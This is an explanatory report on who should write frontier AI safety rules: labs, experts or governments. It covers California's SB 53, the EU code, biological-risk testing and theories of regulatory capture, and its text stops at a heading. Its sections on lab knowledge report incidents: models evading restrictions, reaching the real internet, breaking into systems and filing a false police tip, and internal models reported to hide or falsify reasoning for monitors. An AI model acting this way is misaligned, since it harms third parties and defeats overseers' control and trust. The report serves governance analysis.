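# Who should write the rules for frontier AI: companies, independent experts or governments

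## What are AI control rules, and who can write them?

A frontier lab is a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. An AI control framework is a set of rules for how these companies test, secure, release and monitor advanced AI, and when they must withhold it. (Engineers also use "control" to mean techniques for supervising a model while it works, but this report is about governance.) Companies, governments and independent specialists have all written such rules, and they disagree about who should write them.

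California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is a fair example of such rules. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law targets "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

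A large developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

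Internal models matter because a model can cause trouble before any customer uses it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53 leaves labs to decide whether to withhold a model. The European Union goes further in its code of practice, a detailed guide that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code may put a model on the European market only once they have found its risk acceptable, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

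### Five tasks inside one rule

Somebody has to decide what "acceptable" means there, and that is a different job from testing the model. A rule of this sort bundles together five tasks that people often discuss as if they were one:

1. Setting the goal: naming the harm that the rule exists to prevent.
2. Choosing the acceptable level of risk: deciding how likely that harm may be before a lab has to stop.
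3. Writing the test method: specifying how to measure what the model can do.
4. Checking compliance: finding out whether the lab ran the test properly and reported it honestly.
5. Punishing breaches: imposing fines, suspensions or other sanctions.

A safety goal is different from an acceptable level of risk, which is expressed as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives as a typical safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life. For acceptable risk, the US aviation standard is that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft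 manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation.

Frontier AI has no agreed numerical limit on the risk of harm. Labs mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on how likely anyone is to get hurt. The 2024 AI Seoul Summit set a goal of defining the point at which risks become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

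The labs' own documents do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company safety frameworks, the documents in which labs say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. One company scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It had promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but never defined the phrase. The review also notes that any company that releases models has some risk tolerance, whether or not it writes one down.

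A single statute can divide the five tasks among different groups. In California's SB 53, the legislature set the goal by defining catastrophic risk. It left the thresholds and test methods to each large developer, which must write, publish and follow its own framework, so the legislature and the developers each wrote part of the rules. Checking depends heavily on what the developers disclose, and the state can impose civil penalties.

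### Drafting, advising and approving

Drafting power is the authority to decide the wording of a rule. An adviser supplies facts or opinions, which the drafter can ignore. An approver can accept or reject a text that someone else wrote.

STREAM, a standard for how labs should report their chemical and biological tests, clearly illustrates the first two roles, drafting and advising. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drafted it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Of the eight drafters, one was independent, seven came from research organisations and a university, and none came from a lab. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and the frontier labs for advice. No authority approved the standard, and labs can choose whether to use it.

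Advice can still change a text a great deal, even when the people giving it have no authority over the wording. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes how legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which made the provision for checking compliance much weaker, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

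The power to approve rules can grow until it resembles the power to write them. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes this shift in the history of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1934 Congress gave stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress in 1975 to require SEC approval or review for more of their rules, and to give the SEC more power to alter those rules and issue its own. Private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly determined the content of the rules.

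These roles explain why some apparently opposed positions on AI are compatible. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the labs' technical knowledge should inform federal rules, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, also wants the labs to advise on the rules but not draft them. Both worry about regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. The history of SB 53 suggests that keeping a party from drafting the rules is not enough, since a party with enough political influence can get its wording adopted anyway.

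### The possible authors

The labs know their own models. Domain experts are specialists outside the labs in fields such as biosecurity, computer security, risk management or law, and they know the harms and how other fields have handled them. Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring companies and specialists together to agree on technical standards, which specify how to meet or measure a requirement. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most of these organisations' AI risk standards date from before frontier models and address narrower systems.

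Legislatures can bind everyone and have to face voters. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, considers this decisive because either those who wield AI's power will write its rules or democratic institutions answerable to the public will. Agencies work under the legislature and can employ technical staff. In the United States, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. The public acts mostly through elections, although some researchers have proposed panels that would give it a say in how much risk is acceptable.

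Nobody has settled which of these should do what. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues name the people best placed to work on each unsolved problem. One problem is how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms, for which they name the labs' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, academic researchers and affected members of the public. They don't list regulators there, although they credit a regulator with setting the limit in aviation.

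The ways to divide rule-writing among companies, experts and governments range from self-regulation to direct regulation, with co-regulation in between. Under self-regulation, companies write and police their own rules. Under co-regulation, a public authority sets the goal and has legal power, while companies or experts write the detail. Under direct regulation, the authority writes the detail too. The EU's institutions agreed on official definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), and ruled out both where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake.

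Company safety frameworks began as self-regulation. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, is also close to self-regulation, as is a presidential order of June 2026. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order sets up a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with federal evaluators and explicitly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. SB 53 and the EU's code are forms of co-regulation.

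A body like FINRA falls between voluntary self-regulation and direct regulation. According to Lawfare, it differs from voluntary self-regulation because it has statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes every major lab except Elon Musk's xAI, has none of these. The aviation limit of one in a billion is an example of direct regulation.

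### One rule, worked through

Suppose a rule requires a lab to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described such testing in detail in September 2026, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable has safeguards, while Mythos shows the underlying capabilities.

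People need no expertise to state the goal of preventing mass death from a weapon that an AI model helped to build, but someone has to decide which potential weapon builders the rules should cover. Anthropic sets two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that wants to make a novel weapon and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

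Whoever writes the test method needs the lab's knowledge of its model. A model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests, so a test of it may measure the refusals and miss the model's underlying capabilities. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. An outsider would not have this version unless the lab provided it, and could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

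A biosecurity specialist should decide what to ask the model and how to judge the answers, because a specialist knows which steps defeat most attempts to make a weapon and how much information is already in textbooks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped Anthropic to develop its long virology tasks. Panels of specialists also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

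Specialists are also needed to judge what should stay secret. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, omits the prompt for its task on evading screening. McCaslin and colleagues advise labs to give such sensitive details to an independent third party and leave them out of the public report.

Someone then has to decide what a score of 2 means. With the same scores, Mythos 5.1 fails if the limit is "saves an expert meaningful time" and passes if it is "world-leading expert". Anthropic also considered evidence beyond this scale, but that needed interpreting too. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests the model can make up for missing expertise. But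 the expert panels found weak ideas and poor judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, applied safeguards, and called the remaining catastrophic risk in that category "low, but still not negligible".

Expertise cannot settle whether "not negligible" is good enough. A virologist can say how much time the model saves an attacker, and an engineer can say how often the safeguards fail. Better answers from both would narrow the dispute, but neither can say how much danger other people should bear in exchange for faster medical research. That benefit is real and hard to separate from the danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

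In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them were stopping harmless work, but it kept blocking dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change may well have been right, but one company decided how to balance researchers' access against everyone's safety.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts in which 51–78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. That leaves open which third parties should do so, and the experts' preference carries no special authority on who should set the thresholds.

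Whoever checks compliance needs the lab's level of access and a biologist's expertise, without depending on the lab for money or goodwill. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with some external testers. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers noted that the verdict on CB-2 depended mostly on sessions with human testers. An outsider with access to the model can rerun an automated test, but cannot easily bring a panel of testers back together. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, observes that companies currently grant outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. It proposes writing guaranteed access into any funding agreement with the labs and keeping industry money entirely out of the work of defining "safe".

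Punishment needs legal authority, which neither engineers nor biologists have. Under EU rules, a fine can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to impose it on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, according to CMS. Private bodies have weaker authority to punish. Frazier cites a case in which a US appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. He would let private bodies write standards, run tests and conduct audits, but he thinks an order that suspends a model's release or penalises a lab should come from a federal agency or wait for an independent agency review.

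## Why might the companies that build frontier AI be best placed to write the rules?

Only a body with legal authority can punish a lab, but another body can write the rules. There is a serious case for letting the labs write them. They know things about their systems that nobody else knows, they can revise a rule within days, and companies comply more readily with rules they find workable. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

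### What the labs know

The argument with the most evidence behind it is that the companies have information outsiders lack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

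Outsiders often learn that an unreleased model exists only because its developer mentions it. In August 2026, Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it.

A rule that suits the public models may already be out of date inside the labs. Researchers have long supervised models by having them write out their reasoning and checking it for problems. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The lab's own researchers are the first to find out that a method like this is failing, while an outsider might still sensibly propose making it compulsory.

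The gap could also widen. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. If the companies did so, academics, customers and hobbyists could not test those models.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident in 2026 shows how complete the labs' advantage can be and where it fails. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

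The police didn't know about the tip because the notification email went to spam, and Anthropic didn't notice it either until it checked its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

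That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several other cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says that in most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

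Without Anthropic's logs, the police would probably never have connected the tip with an AI model, which strongly supports the information argument. But nobody read the logs for ten weeks, so during that time Anthropic had the evidence without knowing what it showed. Its expertise also failed to produce a good rule for its own model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. This was one slip in a low-stakes test, and an outside drafter might well have made it too, but it suggests that knowing a system well does not guarantee foreseeing what it will do.

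A more serious set of incidents followed the same pattern. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while assembling files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. No outsider could have run a search on that scale, but Anthropic found the missing case because it was preparing to share files with one.

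### What the labs choose to show

In ordinary times, outsiders can see only part of what frontier developers do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their main models and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many of the indicators, so the true fall may be smaller or larger. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish far more than most do, though IBM has less to hide from competitors than a frontier lab does.

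Even a perfect score would leave out a good deal, because the index covers each company's flagship model and need not include a purely internal one like Model 2. Companies' ratings also depend on the scorecard used. On a different one, which Axios covered, Anthropic and OpenAI earned As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment and governance, far ahead of xAI and Meta.

Labs have legitimate reasons for withholding information. In its October report, Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore have to take the company's word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

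Other reasons have more to do with protecting the company. Guidelight AI Standards, whose chief scientist is the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, graded five labs on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta came last. ZURB, a design company that summarised the grades, cites a lawyer who says labs stay silent because breaking a very specific promise can expose them to a deceptive-marketing claim.

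Frontier AI labs know the most about their systems and also decide how much everyone else learns about them. If knowing more than others earned a lab the right to draft the rules, it could strengthen its claim by disclosing less, which seems a bad incentive to build into any system of rules.

The gap also exists partly because outsiders lack access to the models, and they can be given that access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber testing. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute could find these actions because it was able to test the models itself.

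### Does knowledge justify drafting power?

Even if a lab knew everything about its model and disclosed all of it, somebody would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear. Evidence suggests that the people who know the systems best disagree about this. Some of Mills's sources think the control problem is fixable, while others with similar access think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is one person's impression, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But when a company drafts a rule, the rule reflects the views of the company's leaders, who may disagree with the staff whose expertise was the reason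 to ask the company.

The two leading labs have also made different decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were judging different models, so perhaps each was right about its own. An outsider cannot easily tell whether they decided differently because the models posed different risks or because one company was willing to accept more risk.

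The information gap most directly supports a duty to disclose. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call some industry participation in policy inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators more visibility and technical expertise. A company can provide these without controlling the text of the rules.

Such a duty would have to include a duty to look. California's SB 53 starts its 15-day reporting clock when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a lab that has not searched its logs has no deadline to miss. (The false tip was probably too minor to count under that law anyway.)

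The labs reasonably reply that outsiders easily misread disclosed facts without help from the staff who produced them. Refusals in biology tests are one example, and the transcripts of the cybersecurity incidents are a harder one. Without context, the transcripts show Claude breaking into the systems of real organisations. The staff knew that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, and that a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had connected it to the real internet. They also knew that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. Given this, the break-ins look much more like an honest mistake.

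But the more charitable reading was also incomplete. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, then ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. To its credit, Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. The raw record and the staff's explanation would not have been enough without an experiment on the model.

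The reply therefore shows that a rule-maker needs access to the lab's people and models as well as its documents. One way to get it is through embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to hosting some. The reply would justify letting labs draft the rules only if their knowledge could not reach an outside drafter in time to be useful. That may be true of some of what labs know, because an outsider may not know which question to ask, and a lab engineer might spot a problem only after reading a proposed rule. The outside drafter would solve this by showing the engineer a draft.

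### Speed

Rules for frontier AI can go out of date within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI's importance, but he uses this forecast to argue for slowing down. If he is even roughly right, a rule that takes two years to draft will apply to systems that are no longer in use.

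Labs can move much faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its October report 11 days after finding the false tip, and by then it had already switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. A legislature would have struggled to hold a hearing in that time. OpenAI also brought in new safety practices for Astra before the model's release.

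But a company that can tighten a rule in a week can loosen it just as fast, and much of the pressure on it is to loosen. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but the next company to consider refusing will have seen what happened to Anthropic.

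Revising rules quickly also depends on finding problems quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to learn that it should change its practice, and then at most 11 days to change it.

Besides, only some parts of a rule go out of date quickly. SB 53's definition of catastrophe will make as much sense next year as it does now, but the test for whether a model could cause one may be out of date by then. Speed is therefore a reason to give control of test methods to people who can change them often. Those people could work for a lab, but also for an agency or an independent evaluator with standing access to the models. Amodei himself does not conclude that government should stay out. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* summarises an earlier essay in which he complained that policy was "moving very slowly" and called for binding regulation.

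### Workable rules

One argument is that companies are more likely to comply with rules they helped write. On this view, if an outsider writes a rule that sounds prudent but that a lab cannot sensibly follow, the lab will evade it or comply only on paper, and the regulator will spend its time on exemptions. A company that helped write the rule has fewer excuses and has already worked out how to follow it. This argument is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than the others, at least for AI.

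A rule that forbade labs from ever running a capable model without its safeguards would end the standard cybersecurity tests, which have to run without those safeguards. Any lab engineer would notice this at once, but a legislator might miss it because the rule sounds reasonable.

But "workable" can mean technically possible or cheap. Engineers are the right people to ask whether a rule is technically possible, but when a company discusses the cost, it is negotiating in its own interest. Policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies' motives for trying to influence AI policy include profit, a low regulatory burden and regulatory certainty. High compliance also means little if a rule requires only what the company was going to do anyway. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs could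 "game" the benchmarks on which regulation relies. This would be even easier for a lab that had written the benchmark.

Companies may also disagree about which rules are workable. Anthropic finds embedded evaluators workable and wants governments to require its competitors to accept them. It may be right, but xAI or Meta would be following a rival's rule, without the willingness to comply that comes from having written it. Quick revision also becomes a burden once a rule covers more than one company. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

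Most of the practical benefit seems available without letting the labs write the rules. Consultation like that used to draft STREAM lets an engineer object to an impossible test before anyone requires it.

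## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be recognised?

When a lab engineer tells someone drafting AI rules that a proposed test is impossible, the drafter often can't tell whether the objection is good technical advice or lobbying. Those who fear it is lobbying are worried about regulatory capture. People use the term loosely, sometimes for anything a company wanted and got. Scholars define it more narrowly, and some have proposed ways to test for it.

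### Why a bad rule can win

The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries buy with campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." In the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he accepts that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry.

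Industries want help from governments because governments can coerce people and firms can't. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list the four things that Stigler thought industries wanted: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Industries usually don't choose subsidies first, because new firms can enter and claim a share. A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms, and it can be as inconspicuous as a clause that exempts them from a new requirement.

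Stigler's explanation of why a democracy might pass a rule even though it costs the public more than it earns the industry draws on the problem of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson had set out six years earlier. Suppose a rule is worth $600 million to six firms and costs each of 330 million people $3. The public loses $990 million, so the country is $390 million worse off. But each firm has $100 million at stake, which gives it far more reason to lobby for the rule than any one person has to fight it.

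A lobbying campaign that would raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points is worth up to $10 million to a single firm, even if the other five pay nothing. Stopping that campaign is worth 30 cents to a citizen, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read about the rule. Citizens could in theory raise $330 million by giving a dollar each, but each of them does better by keeping the dollar and letting others pay, so they never raise it. Engstrom (2013) describes capture of this kind as a structural problem that lets some interests systematically win out over others.

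The arithmetic explains why firms might win, but Stigler's evidence that they did was thin. He found that in the 1930s, American states with shorter rail hauls set tighter limits on truck weight, and inferred that railroads had used the limits to hold back a competitor. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and can also allow heavy trucks at less risk. The same pattern could therefore appear if legislators cared only about road safety. Later events also fit the theory poorly. Within a decade or so of its publication, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, where regulation had protected existing firms, and new environmental rules took effect despite industry's opposition.

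### Capture that weakens rules

The same arithmetic works against good rules. Suppose a safety rule would cost six firms $600 million in total and save 330 million people $3 each. The country would be $390 million better off with the rule, but each firm would save $100 million on average by stopping it, and no citizen has much reason to defend it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the public interest would warrant. They think much of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind, rather than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. One way firms can weaken regulation is through preemption, in which federal law or a federal agency overrides state laws on the same subject.

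A dispute over credit card late fees shows how preemption can help an industry, and how hard it is to tell whether capture has occurred. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, recounts that in 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because of the state's favourable regulation. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

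The bank plainly benefited, and the timing looks suspicious. Yet Kwak, a critic of the period's bank regulation, does not claim to have proved capture. Freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper, and the regulator may simply have thought the statute meant this.

Wei and colleagues note that most people who talk about capture in AI policy mean only Stigler's kind, in which established companies support strict rules to keep out newcomers. A company could want both kinds of capture at once, with licences that few rivals can obtain and lenient inspections for the companies that hold them.

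### Capture without bribes

In Stigler's theory, politicians want votes, money and jobs from an industry. Later writers have described how an industry can get its way with officials who want none of these from it.

One way regulatory capture can happen is through information capture. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) traces the problem to a well-meant rule that American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed regulation, with no limit on length. A company with a large stake can send letters, data, technical memoranda and petitions for years, while public-interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out. The agency then hears mostly from the industry, which is also the side most likely to sue. Staff who are short of time may even be relieved to let the industry write the rule.

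According to Wagner, this can happen even to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include withholding facts or giving misleading ones, and agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers toward some problems and away from others.

A frontier lab could publish too little for outsiders to check, or so much technical detail that only another lab has the staff to read it. A legal duty to disclose would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, unless the regulator employs people who can understand what the labs send.

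Cultural capture is subtler. Kwak argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or who move in the same social circles. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave some participants "star" status after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. An executive from another office mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for a member of the bureau, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

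The story doesn't show that the regulator made a single bad decision. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find. Scholars also haven't agreed on a single concept of cultural capture. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of it and ten mechanisms. A regulator who agrees with a lab because its argument was good looks much like one who agrees because its staff were impressive, so someone determined to see cultural capture could find it whenever a regulator and a lab agree.

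### Two tests

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, donations or the prospect of a job. By this definition, it isn't capture when officials write a bad rule without industry's involvement, or when companies lobby successfully for a rule that benefits the public.

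Carpenter and Moss set a higher bar. Anyone who alleges capture should provide:

1. A model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong.
2. Evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this test, neither a motive nor a benefit is proof of capture. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads." Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one interested observer expected. They think the strongest American case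 is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, but even there they find the third kind of evidence hard to establish.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases. It excludes Wagner's unintended information capture and any cultural capture that companies did not intend, although these may harm the public just as much as deliberate capture. A strict test seems right for accusing a company of wrongdoing. A legislature deciding who should draft a rule needs less proof, because it can guard against a risk before anyone has done anything wrong.

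### A licence for frontier models

Suppose a government plans to require a licence for training frontier models. In the draft law, a public laboratory runs the safety tests for small developers free of charge. The licence would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm a year and cost $1 billion in testing and lost competition, a net gain of $4 billion. The largest labs then lobby for every developer to pay for its own tests, and the legislature agrees. Several small rivals give up. The models that remain are as safe as they would have been under the draft, but the annual cost rises to $3 billion, so the net gain falls to $2 billion. (The figures are invented.)

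The influence is easy to identify under Wei and colleagues' definition, which includes lobbying as a mechanism. Whether the outcome goes against the public interest depends on what the law is compared with. The final law is $2 billion better than no licence, which suggests that it isn't capture, but $2 billion worse than the draft, which suggests that the change to the draft was capture. Wei and colleagues deliberately leave open which outcomes count as capture in AI policy, because people disagree about its goals. Their 17 interviews produced 14 goals.

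Carpenter and Moss's test focuses on the change. Here, the public interest is modelled as benefits minus costs, and the shift is the lost $2 billion. The cause is harder to establish. The labs may have known that the change would drive out rivals and pushed for it anyway, or the finance ministry may have already decided to save the cost of the public laboratory. In the second case, the labs profited without capturing anything. To distinguish between them, an investigator would want the successive drafts, the dates of meetings and the labs' internal messages.

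If the labs did cause the change, Carpenter and Moss would call it weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit but still leaves the public better off than having no rule. The obvious remedy is to bring back the public laboratory and keep the licence. Under strong capture, scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely would serve the public better.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that the licence prevents $5 billion of harm. Someone who thinks advanced AI is less dangerous might put the figure at only $1 billion. The final law would then leave the public $2 billion worse off each year, and weak capture would become strong capture, although the text and the lobbying are the same. Two people who agree on everything the labs did can therefore still disagree about how badly the labs captured the law. Evidence about lobbying would not settle this, because their disagreement is about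 how dangerous the models are.

### Accusations that serve an industry

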